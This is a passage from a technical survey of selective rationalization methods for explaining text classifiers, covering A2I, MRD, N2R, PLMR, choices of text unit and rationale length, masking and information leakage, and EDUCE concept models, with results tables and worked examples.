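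A2I adds an attacker, a second selector trained to make the predictor give the wrong label. For a negative review, the attacker looks for words that the predictor will classify as positive. It can pick a full stop if the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", but if the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will often find none in the review.

The predictor's loss then gets an additional term, the instruction loss, which trains the predictor to give both labels a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's words. If the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the full stop, the instruction loss is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.20. The instruction loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the probability is 0.5. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the selector and predictor.

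The attacker will sometimes find real praise in a negative review, and the instruction loss then works against correct evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate how far. Suppose a phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the selector always picks it from the former, and the attacker always picks it from the latter. The predictor then settles on a probability for "positive" of

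1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

The formula gives 0.93 for "kind", which has shares of 30% and 5%, so the word remains useful evidence. But it still gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review. The instruction loss therefore rewards empty clues less than real evidence, but still rewards them.

The attacker changed the predictor's label very often without the instruction loss and about half the time with it, which is close to chance. The table gives token F1 on the beer reviews with about 10% of the words selected. The last column is for fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose rationale length Liu and colleagues did not control.

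| Aspect | 2016 design | 2016 design + A2I | FR | FR + A2I | FR, BERT | FR + A2I, BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 60.2 |
| Aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 34.8 | 40.5 | 59.8 |
| Palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 50.4 |

A2I raised token F1 in every comparison, including at 20% and 30% length and on the hotel reviews. It also helped the BERT versions, although they remained far behind the small recurrent networks. With two worked examples instead of fine-tuning, Llama scored only 15.7 to 20.6 on beer but 41.1 to 51.6 on hotels, where it beat FR with A2I on service and cleanliness. Llama sometimes described the review's tone instead of quoting the evidence. These results are a poor guide to the much larger models available now.

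All the text results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that consistent gains across 12 settings rule out chance. This consistency suggests that A2I helps, but it doesn't establish how much. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) later ran A2I with five seeds and rationales about 15% of the text's length. A2I improved on the 2016 design by 0.6 points for beer appearance, 1.8 for aroma, 0.3 for hotel service and 0.9 for cleanliness. Developers should therefore not expect the nine-point gain for appearance.

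### When the data contain a misleading clue

The selector can choose the wrong text even when it works perfectly with the predictor. Joint training rewards mutual information between the rationale and the label, so it favours any text that helps predict the label. In the hotel example, that can include "spotless", although the label is about service. FR made a similar mistake on a hotel review labelled for cleanliness, selecting remarks about breakfast and friendly staff that are positive but have little to do with cleanliness.

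One remedy is an invariance penalty. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called INVRAT, which divides the data into groups, or "environments", and penalises features whose relationship with the label changes between them. Suppose "spotless" goes with good service in 90% of the reviews on one website and 60% on another, while praise for the staff goes with good service in 85% on both. The penalty would then favour the praise for the staff. But the developer needs to know enough about the misleading features to choose groups in which their relationship with the label differs, and the method doesn't penalise features whose relationship with the label is the same in every group.

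Liu and colleagues object to penalties more generally because their weight is hard to set. If the penalty is too weak, the selector still prefers a spurious feature to irrelevant text. If it is too strong, it can drown out the difference between irrelevant text and real evidence. Their own criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy or MRD, avoids the problem by measuring what happens when the selected text is missing. For a text X and a rationale Z, the selector maximises

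D( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X without Z) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the second distribution over labels differs from the first.

Take a dataset in which half the labels are positive. Feature C, the real evidence, always equals the label Y. Feature S, the spurious one, agrees with the label 80% of the time, and feature N is noise. Before seeing any text, a reader is uncertain by 1 bit. After seeing S alone, the remaining uncertainty is

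−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

S therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the label. But removing S does not change the prediction, because C still determines the label. Removing C leaves only S to predict from, which gives the true label a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, so the average divergence is 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits.

| Selected feature | Information about the label | Divergence when removed |
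|---|---|---|
| C, real evidence | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| S, spurious | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| N, noise | 0 | 0 |

A selector that starts on noise can lower its loss by moving to S under mutual information, but only by moving to C under MRD. To get the same result with a penalty, the developer would have to set the penalty to exactly 0.28 bits for S and to a different amount for every other spurious feature. Reversing the two distributions in D would make the divergence for C infinite, because the wrong label has zero probability given the full text.

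The example works because C alone determines the label. If the remarks about the staff are vague, "spotless" may still improve the prediction, in which case removing it makes the prediction worse. MRD also has a problem with repeated evidence. If two sentences are each enough to determine the label, removing only one changes nothing, so MRD rewards the selector only for picking both. If the length limit allows only one of them, MRD can't distinguish it from noise.

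The predictor is trained to classify both the full text and the text without the rationale, while the selector is trained to make the two predictions differ. If the selector encoded the label in its choice of words, the gaps would help the predictor classify the remaining text, which would work against the selector's objective. But the predictor never trains on the rationale alone, and Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for this method. A developer who wants predictions based only on the rationale would have to train another predictor on the selected words, as in the last step of FRESH.

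MRD was tested on the original beer reviews, whose ratings are correlated, and on the hotel reviews. The table gives average token F1 over five seeds with about 10% of the words selected. MCD, an earlier criterion from the same group as MRD, makes the prediction from the rationale match the prediction from the full text.

| Dataset | 2016 design | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
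| Beer, aroma | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

Only the gain over MCD on palate is large compared with the variation between seeds. The 2016 design's low average on aroma has a standard deviation of 21.7, so its runs must have varied widely. When training this design, it helps to run several seeds and read a sample of the rationales from each.

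INVRAT scored 36.2, 40.1 and 39.5 on the three beer aspects, lower than the 2016 design without any penalty. This is weak evidence against INVRAT because Liu and colleagues copied its scores from another study, and the same model can score very differently from study to study. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan and Yu, 2025) cites a score of 23.6 for the 2016 design on the original appearance reviews at 10% length, while the MRD study obtained 60.0 in the same setting. That gap is larger than most improvements reported for new methods, so comparisons deserve much weight only when the same researchers trained and tuned all the models.

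### Finding the rest of the evidence

A rationale can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose two independent remarks each point to the right label 90% of the time. Selecting one reduces the uncertainty about the label by 0.53 bits, but adding the other reduces it by only another 0.21 bits. Training therefore gives the selector little reward for adding the second remark.

To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues took human-marked rationales for beer aroma, replaced some of the words with random words from the same review, and gave the results to a trained predictor. Accuracy rose with the share of rationale words, but the gains slowed once that share passed about 60%. The length of the encoder's output vector kept growing, and grew faster at the highest shares.

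N2R therefore trains the selector to make this vector as long as possible, while the predictor still learns to classify the rationale by minimizing cross-entropy. The idea is that a trained network passes on some directions of its input and suppresses others. For example, suppose a layer keeps the first number of a vector and sets the second to zero. The inputs (5, 0) and (0, 5) are equally long, but their outputs have lengths 5 and 0. A long output vector thus suggests that the network has learned to use the input.

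The next table shows token F1 over five seeds with about 15% of the words selected. The last column shows results for the new objective combined with the usual prediction loss, which gives the selector more guidance early in training.

| Dataset | 2016 design | N2R | N2R + prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
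| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combined version was best on all four datasets, and it is easy to try because it needs no additional network. It does not solve the problem of spurious features, though. If the predictor has learned to use "spotless", selecting that word may well lengthen the vector too.

### Why larger pre-trained encoders did worse

BERT can select worse rationales than a small recurrent network, even though it classifies text better. In Yuan and Yu's experiments on beer aroma, the 2016 design scored 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. FR scored 53.7 with the recurrent network and 39.5 with BERT. With BERT, the 2016 design often predicted the right label from nearly meaningless text. In 47.7% of the test reviews, its prediction was correct although the rationale covered at most a fifth of the marked words and at least 30% of it was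 punctuation or function words such as prepositions and articles.

Yuan and Yu attribute this to the similarity of the token vectors in BERT's last layer. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every token's vector, so the last layer's vector for a comma may contain much the same information as its vector for "stale". They summed the variance of each vector dimension across a text's tokens. In BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, three pre-trained models of similar design, the total was much smaller in the last layer than in the others. The total also shrinks if all the vectors become shorter, so a smaller total does not prove that the tokens are harder to tell apart.

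Selecting from an earlier layer is a more direct test. Yuan and Yu's method, PLMR, uses the first seven of BERT's 12 layers as the selector and the other five as the predictor. The selector discards irrelevant tokens in two stages, so they can no longer influence the remaining tokens. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and an extra term pushes the loss on the rationale below the loss on the full text.

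When Yuan and Yu varied the number of layers in the selector, token F1 peaked at seven. This fits their explanation, although a larger selector also leaves fewer layers for the predictor. The next table compares BERT-based methods at a rationale length of about 10%. CR, a 2023 method, estimates how necessary and sufficient each token is.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
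| 2016 design | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement remains without the full-text terms, so it seems to come from selecting in the middle layers and discarding tokens in stages. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate comparison with recurrent models, also at about 10% length, Yuan and Yu report scores of 70.0, 69.2 and 56.6 for PLMR. Larger versions of the three pre-trained models did about as well as the smaller ones on appearance, with scores between 88.3 and 89.3 at about 20% length.

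New training objectives also help BERT without changing the layer. With rationales of about 10% length, MRD scored 54.6 for appearance and 55.1 for aroma, and N2R scored 49.9 and 57.6. MRD's scores are still below the 65.7 and 68.1 it reached with recurrent networks.

Splitting one pre-trained model between selector and predictor can also weaken the guarantee that unselected words don't directly influence the prediction. By the seventh layer, the vector for "kind" contains information from the rest of the review, so if the predictor receives that vector, words outside the rationale can still affect the label. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to give the predictor the selected words themselves and have it process them from the first layer.

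## Choosing text units, rationale length and position information

Before training a selector, a developer must decide whether it picks words, sentences or paragraphs, how much text it may pick, and whether the predictor receives the selected text's position in the original. These choices affect both accuracy and what a reader can learn from the rationale.

### Words or sentences

In the hotel review, the second sentence praises the spotless room and complains about the noisy street. A word-level selector can pick "spotless" alone, which would show if the classifier relies on that word. A sentence-level selector has to pick the praise and the complaint together, so the reader cannot tell which one mattered. But single words lose their context. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a negative film review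 in which a word-based method highlighted "worst". A sentence-based method highlighted the whole sentence, which showed that the reviewer meant the villain and not the screenplay.

Sentences also make post-hoc explanation easier, because there are far fewer possible selections to test. The hotel review has four sentences, so a developer can run the classifier on all 16 selections, compared with about 1.1 trillion for single words.

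Removing whole sentences also leaves more natural text than removing scattered words. Rychener and colleagues removed one random sentence from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the same number of random words from a second copy. As a group, BERT's vectors for the altered passages lay 4.1 from its vectors for the originals when sentences were removed, and 8.6 when words were. A classifier trained on whole texts is therefore more likely to behave normally when a sentence is missing than when scattered words are.

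Their own method, GUTEK, removes a few sentences at a time and fits a linear model to the changes in the classifier's output. They tested it on classifiers that judge whether a passage answers a question, and counted the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. For one of the classifiers, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 with ten altered copies of each passage, while LIME scored 37.7 with ten copies and 58.0 with 100. The test favours methods that score sentences, because LIME scores words and the researchers had to add up its scores for each sentence. It also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since the classifier may have relied on other sentences.

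Words are the better unit for short texts, such as tweets or the single sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Phrases lie between words and sentences, and some concept models take them from a sentence's grammatical parse.

Word-level rationales can also be fairly readable. *Think Rationally about What You See* (2023) extracts continuous rationales for relation extraction, the task of deciding how two people or things named in a sentence are related. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. On one dataset, perplexity was 3.75 for the original sentences, 5.13 for its rationales and 11.37 for those from Bastings and colleagues' design. People who saw only the paper's rationales labelled the relation slightly more accurately than people who saw the full sentences (F1 scores of 95.5 versus 94.3). People still rated the full sentences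 as slightly more informative.

### A bottleneck made of sentences

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, trained a selector and a predictor jointly on whole sentences. The selector gives each sentence j a probability pⱼ, and training minimises

prediction loss + β Σⱼ [ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / π) + (1 − pⱼ) ln((1 − pⱼ) / (1 − π)) ]

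Here π is the target share of sentences, and the weight β controls how strongly training enforces it. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selector's probability for a sentence and the target. With π = 0.2, a probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the sum, a probability of 1 (certain selection) adds 1.61, and a probability of 0 (certain rejection) adds 0.22. Training therefore favors moving a probability away from the target only when this reduces the rest of the loss by more than the weighted penalty it adds.

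A penalty that applies only above the target does not lengthen rationales that are too short. On BoolQ, with a 20% target, such a penalty produced rationales containing 4% of the sentences, compared with 22% for the new objective. On MultiRC, with a 25% target, the figures were 11% and 26%.

The table gives classification F1 in percent, averaged over five seeds. For the third column of scores, the selector also learned from human rationales for 25% of the training examples. The last column is for a model that received only human-marked rationales in both training and testing.

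| Dataset | Full text | Selected sentences | Selected sentences, 25% human rationales | Human rationales only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that a quarter of the human rationales closes the gap to the full text on FEVER, MultiRC and BoolQ, three of the five datasets. The evidence is convincing for FEVER and MultiRC, but on BoolQ the gap grew from 0.4 points without human rationales to 2.2 points with them. On Evidence Inference, part of the problem arose before selection. The researchers first cut each long document to one passage by word overlap with the question, and only 51.8% of these passages contained any human-marked evidence.

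Human rationales also made the selections much more plausible on some datasets. Token F1 rose from 42.7 to 63.9 on FEVER and from 24.9 to 54.0 on MultiRC, but only from 27.5 to 28.2 on film reviews. Annotation can still be a lot of work, since a quarter of FEVER's training set is about 24,500 examples.

A word-level version scored 93.5 on film reviews, compared with 84.0 for the sentence-level version, but it also used a different network, so these results do not show whether sentences are a better unit than words.

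### Paragraphs in human rights cases

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) uses about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its model predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant claimed a state had violated, and selects whole numbered paragraphs from the facts of the case as the rationale. A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. All cases also have a rougher set of rationales, the paragraphs that the court cited in its decision.

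Setting a target length worked well for paragraphs, as it had for words. The selector picked 90% of the paragraphs on average without a target and 32% with a target of 30%. The penalty on breaks worked for words but not for paragraphs. The next table shows the effect of increasing its weight. R-precision is the share of correct paragraphs among the model's top k, where k is the number of paragraphs in the reference rationale.

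| Weight of the penalty on breaks | Paragraphs selected | R-precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 39.0 |
| 0.01 | 31.3% | 34.1 |
| 0.1 | 49.4% | 23.9 |

The first drop is within the variation between runs, but the second is larger. The penalty makes sense for words, because a phrase is easier to read than scattered words. Paragraphs in these cases are already coherent, and the facts appear in chronological order, so relevant facts can be far apart.

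Chalkidis and colleagues also changed the complement predictor from 2019, which classifies the unselected text. A suitable gap between its loss and the main predictor's is hard to find when the model predicts 40 labels, some of them rare and some much easier than others, so they trained the model to make the vectors for the selected and unselected paragraphs dissimilar. They also added a constraint called singularity, which requires the selection to predict the labels better than a random selection of the target length.

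On the 50 cases marked by the expert, R-precision was 51.9 with only the length target, 48.9 with the original complement loss, 50.9 with the vector version and 53.6 with singularity. Random paragraphs scored 35.1. The ranking of the constraints is uncertain because the standard deviations were 2 to 7 points. The model with singularity had a classification F1 of 70.5 on the paragraphs it selected, compared with 73.7 for a model without masking. It scored 55.9 on the paragraphs it had not selected, so those paragraphs also contained a good deal of evidence.

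Selecting whole paragraphs avoids the unreadable fragments that Namazov and colleagues' legal expert criticised in cases from the same court, but the selected paragraph can still be the wrong one. For example, the models tended to pick any mention of a medical examination as evidence of alleged torture, even when the case contained nothing concrete to support the allegation.

### Long documents

For longer texts, another choice is how much context the network processes at once. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) scored individual words with Longformer, a 2020 transformer that handles long texts by letting each token attend to only some of the others. They compared it with RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, applied to one sentence at a time. A final layer then weighted the words from all sentences and combined them into a prediction. The table shows results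 for two versions of a film review dataset, one with evidence marked for positive reviews and the other for negative reviews.

| Method | Token F1, positive | Token F1, negative | Document F1, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.5 | 6.0 | – |
| Longformer, attention weights | 5.9 | 5.7 | 94.4 / 94.6 |
| Longformer, ranked word scores | 14.1 | 19.6 | 92.6 / 93.9 |
| RoBERTa by sentence, ranked word scores | 25.5 | 27.3 | 91.9 / 90.8 |

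Longformer's attention weights were no better than random scores at finding the words that people had marked. Training every word's score improved the results. An earlier method had adjusted only the highest and lowest scores in each document, but a ranked version of it pushes a set share of the scores towards the document's label and the rest towards zero. Processing each sentence separately improved the results further and shortened training by more than a quarter.

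Processing sentences separately also reduced accuracy, because the network could no longer relate words in different sentences. On one set of essays by learners of English, document F1 fell from 89.1 to 81.3, and the word scores were no better than Longformer's. Most of these essays were short enough for an ordinary transformer. Separate processing therefore seems worth trying when single sentences contain the evidence, as in film reviews, but less so when the label depends on the whole text. Bujel and colleagues measured only plausibility. Low-scoring words still contribute to the prediction in their model, so its highlights, unlike a selected rationale, are not guaranteed to include every word the prediction uses.

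### How much text to select

In the beer experiments of Liu and colleagues, the ordinary selector and predictor, without their A2I method, gave these results at three lengths:

| Aspect (share marked by people) | Selected | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (18.5%) | 10.1% | 79.7 | 69.3 | 37.6 | 48.8 |
| | 19.8% | 86.3 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.1 |
| | 30.4% | 84.3 | 52.9 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
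| Aroma (15.6%) | 10.0% | 82.9 | 81.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| | 20.7% | 84.5 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 49.8 |
| | 30.7% | 81.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 52.0 |
| Palate (12.4%) | 9.3% | 84.7 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 58.7 |
| | 20.1% | 82.6 | 47.6 | 77.0 | 58.8 |
| | 30.1% | 87.1 | 29.3 | 71.0 | 41.5 |

No single rationale length suits all three labels. Appearance scores best at 20% of the text, which is close to the share that people marked. Aroma scores best at 10%, although people marked more than that. The correctly selected words make up 0.813 × 10.0 = 8.1% of the text at a length of 10%, and 0.436 × 20.7 = 9.0% at 20.7%. Selecting another 10.7% of the text therefore added correct words amounting to only 0.9% of the text.

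This may have more to do with training than with aroma. FR, the design with a shared encoder, scored 64.2, 69.4 and 53.2 on aroma at the same three lengths, so it did best at 20%. For all three aspects, FR's best length was the one closest to the share of text that people marked. These figures also come from single training runs. On palate, the ordinary design's recall fell when the rationale grew from 20% to 30%, which should not happen if the selector only adds words to a good selection.

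Accuracy is a poor guide to the right rationale length. For palate, the setting with the highest accuracy, 87.1%, also had the lowest token F1. On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues found that longer rationales raised accuracy but agreed less with the short passages people had marked.

Longer rationales are not always more helpful to readers. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) showed people the selected words from 200 film reviews in random order and asked them to guess the label. With five words per review, the guesses matched the classifier's prediction 89.3% of the time. With an average of 27 words, selected using the same classifier's attention weights, they matched 86.5% of the time. On 200 sentence pairs, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the guesses matched more often with 13 words (75.3%) than with four (70.0%). The differences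 are small for 200 texts, but plausibly a few strong words can reveal an opinion, while an inference needs more of the sentence.

The usual solution is to have people mark a sample of texts and use the average share they mark as the target. Without such a sample, the developer can compare several lengths or let the user choose the number of selected features, as *Learning to Explain* (2018), the paper that introduced L2X, recommends. A fixed percentage can also produce rationales of very different lengths. Ten percent of the hotel review is four words, but ten percent of an average BoolQ document is about 360 tokens, which few people would want to check. If text lengths in a collection vary widely, it is sensible to limit the number of words as well.

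### Blanking the other words or deleting them

Suppose the selector picks "kind" and "fixed", the 24th and 26th words of the hotel review. Many models blank the other 38 words in place. Liu and colleagues do this by multiplying those words' embeddings by zero, and other models replace the words with a mask token. The predictor then receives 40 positions, two of which contain a word. If the developer deletes the other words instead, the predictor receives only "kind" in position 1 and "fixed" in position 2.

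Blanking preserves the distances between words, which can matter for meaning. For example, if the selector picks "not" and "good" from "The room was not large, but the staff were good", deletion produces "not good", which the guest never wrote. With blanking, the predictor can learn that a "not" six words earlier probably modifies another word.

However, the positions can also serve as a code for the label. In a text of 20 words, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to select two positions. Since log₂ 190 = 7.6, the pattern can carry up to 7.6 bits, while a label with two equally common classes needs only one. Joint training can reward such a code, as Jethani and colleagues' lemma on encoding shows. Its capacity depends on what the selector may pick:

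| Selection from the 40-word hotel review | Possible masks | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| any ten words | 847,660,528 | 29.7 bits |
| ten consecutive words | 31 | 5.0 bits |
| one of the four sentences | 4 | 2.0 bits |

Requiring larger units or unbroken passages gives a selector far fewer ways to encode the label in its choice of text, but even choosing one sentence out of four is enough to signal a two-class label. These are upper limits on what a selector could transmit, and a trained selector may not use any of this capacity.

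Deleting the unselected words hides the positions of the selected words but not their number. If the selector may pick between one and ten words, the count can take ten values and so carry up to 3.3 bits of information. Fixing the number of words prevents this, but the selector can still signal the label by choosing between a comma and a full stop.

A compromise is to delete the unselected words but put one marker wherever words are missing between two selected ones. "Not [gap] good" then differs from "not good", but the marker doesn't show how many words are missing. With two selected words, the presence or absence of the marker still shows whether they were neighbours, which is at most one bit but again enough to encode a two-class label.

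With a transformer, the developer has to delete the other words before the model numbers the positions. Otherwise "kind" keeps the number 24, and the code is still available after the other words are gone.

### How unselected words leak in through context

Neither blanking nor deletion fully hides the unselected words if attention has already mixed their vectors into those of the selected words. This can happen when one pre-trained model is split between selector and predictor. Suppose the attention weights for "kind" in one layer are 0.5 for the word itself, 0.3 for "staff" and 0.2 for "spotless". A fifth of the weighted average for "kind" then comes from "spotless". Masking "spotless" after this layer removes the vector at its position but not the information that has already reached "kind".

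To prevent this, the predictor has to start from the original word embeddings and also mask the attention. Before the network turns attention scores into weights, the developer sets the score of every unselected token to minus infinity. Those tokens then get a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. In the example, the weights become 0.625 for "kind" and 0.375 for "staff".

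Masking has to happen in every layer, because a single unmasked layer is enough for "spotless" to influence "kind". Paranjape and colleagues apply the same mask in all layers of the predictor and in every attention head (one of the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer). The masking does not renumber the remaining tokens, so the developer has to handle a possible position code separately.

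Chalkidis and colleagues discard the unselected paragraphs only after two transformer layers have let all the paragraphs exchange information. They acknowledge that some information from the discarded paragraphs probably leaks into the selected ones. A lawyer who sees a selected paragraph about an arrest therefore can't rule out that a discarded paragraph about a medical examination contributed to the prediction.

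Bujel and colleagues process each sentence separately, which prevents information from leaking between sentences but not between words in the same sentence. A rationale made of whole sentences would therefore contain no information from the rest of the text, but one made of single words still could.

To test for leakage, the developer keeps the mask and the selected words fixed, replaces all the other words with random ones, and runs the predictor again. If nothing leaks, the output stays the same apart from rounding errors.

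### What is lost without word order

Some models also drop the order of the selected words. This makes a rationale easy to process, but "kind, not rude" and "rude, not kind" become the same explanation. The selector could avoid this by picking only "kind" from the first phrase and only "rude" from the second, but then it has already resolved the negation, and the reader cannot check how.

Treviso and Martins treat an explanation as an unordered set of words that a person or a simple linear classifier uses to reproduce a prediction. They also report how well such a classifier does on the full texts, compared with a recurrent network that processes the words in order:

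| Dataset | Unordered words | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 69.8% | 78.3% |

The gap is small for news topics, where single words often identify the topic, and larger for inference between sentences. Word order explains only part of the gap, because the two models also differ in their ability to combine words. In the inference task, only the first sentence was unordered.

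Larger units make this loss less serious. Chalkidis and colleagues combine the selected paragraphs by taking the highest value in each vector dimension, which discards the order of the paragraphs. But BERT has already processed the words within each paragraph in order, so the effect of a negation there is preserved. Similarly, concept models like EDUCE can use word order to detect a concept in an excerpt, but the predictor receives no positions, so its output cannot depend on which concept came first. That would matter for a review that begins with complaints and ends with "but they fixed everything".

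No published experiment seems to train the same rationale or concept model with and without position information while keeping everything else fixed. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) treats the masking function as a design choice, but most papers mention it only in passing. A useful comparison would train one model with blanking, one with deletion and one with deletion and shuffling, each at the same rationale length and with several seeds. If accuracy fell with deletion but the EVAL-X score did not, the model with blanking had probably used positions to encode the prediction. If shuffling lowered both, word order probably contributed real evidence.

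### Misleading text at the start or the end

The position of a sentence also affects whether the selector picks it. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) added one misleading sentence to each test text without changing the correct label. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the source text. They compared BERT versions of Paranjape and colleagues' design and SPECTRA, the method without random draws, with an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy before and after the change, averaged over insertions at the start and the end.

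| Dataset | Full text | Paranjape and colleagues' design | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Selection protected the predictor on the first three datasets because the selector often left out the added sentence. Selection failed on the hotel reviews. When the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the first design selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. The selector had evidently learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

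The averages don't show how much the position of the added sentence matters. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, adding the misleading sentence lowered the F1 of Paranjape and colleagues' design from 77.1 to 72.1 when it came at the end and to 40.9 when it came at the start. SQuAD is not a classification task, but accuracy on FEVER also fell more when the sentence came first. On FEVER and MultiRC, the selectors picked the added sentence less often the closer it was to the end. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learn where evidence usually appears in the training data. The experiment shows that these models are sensitive to position, but not whether they would perform better without position information.

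In Paranjape and colleagues' design, training on human rationales increased the accuracy lost to misleading text from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 1.8 to 5.0 points on MultiRC. On MultiRC, the selector found more of the real evidence after this training, but it also picked the added misleading sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. This limits the value of the earlier result that a quarter of the human rationales can close the gap to the full text, because that result came from unaltered test texts.

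As a simple remedy, Chen and colleagues also inserted two random Wikipedia sentences at random positions during training and taught the selector not to pick them. On FEVER texts with a misleading sentence, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.0% without human rationales and from 81.4% to 86.1% with them. The selectors also became less sensitive to the position of the misleading sentence, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims.

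## Discovering concepts without concept labels

Suppose a classifier predicts whether the guest in the hotel review would come back. The evidence is now mixed, because the room was spotless and the staff were kind, but the street was noisy and the breakfast was cold. A good rationale would contain all four points. It would not show how much each one affected the prediction, because how the predictor combines the selected words is as hard to follow as before.

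In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) object that most rationale models make a single overall selection of text, while people usually justify their opinion of a product by weighing the aspects they care about. Chang and colleagues select a separate rationale for each class, which sorts the evidence by the class it supports but not by the aspect it concerns.

Concepts can sort a classifier's evidence by subject. A developer can list the concepts in advance, but the list may omit something the classifier needs. The methods below find concepts without a list, either during training or afterwards in the classifier's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). They can find evidence that nobody thought to list, but someone then has to work out what each concept means.

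### One review through three concepts

In *EDUCE*, the developer chooses only the number of concepts. For each concept, a recurrent network processes the whole text and picks an excerpt of 3 to 10 consecutive words. The model averages the embeddings of these words, uses the average to compute the probability that the concept is present, and draws a 1 with that probability or a 0 otherwise. A linear classifier then predicts the label from these ones and zeros alone.

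With three concepts and invented numbers, the hotel review might give this result:

| Concept | Excerpt | Probability of presence | Value | Weight for "returns" | Weight for "does not return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The staff were kind" | 0.94 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | "Breakfast was cold" | 0.88 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | "small but spotless" | 0.07 | 0 | −1.1 | 1.3 |

The vector is (1, 1, 0). The score for "returns" is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, and the score for "does not return" is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. The difference of 1.1 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) = 0.75 that the guest returns. Without concept 1, the scores would be −0.6 and 0.5, and the probability would fall to 0.25. Three concepts allow only eight vectors, so a developer could list every prediction the final step can make.

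The concepts have no names in the model, but someone who compares excerpts from many reviews might name them "praises the staff", "complains about the food" and "complains about dirt".

The prediction loss doesn't require a concept's excerpts to be similar. For concept 1, the model could select remarks about staff in one review and about parking in the next, as long as the vector predicts the label. *EDUCE* therefore trains a second classifier to identify a concept from an excerpt that switched it on. This classifier's loss is high if the excerpts for concepts 1 and 2 are both about breakfast, so training pushes the two concepts toward different content.

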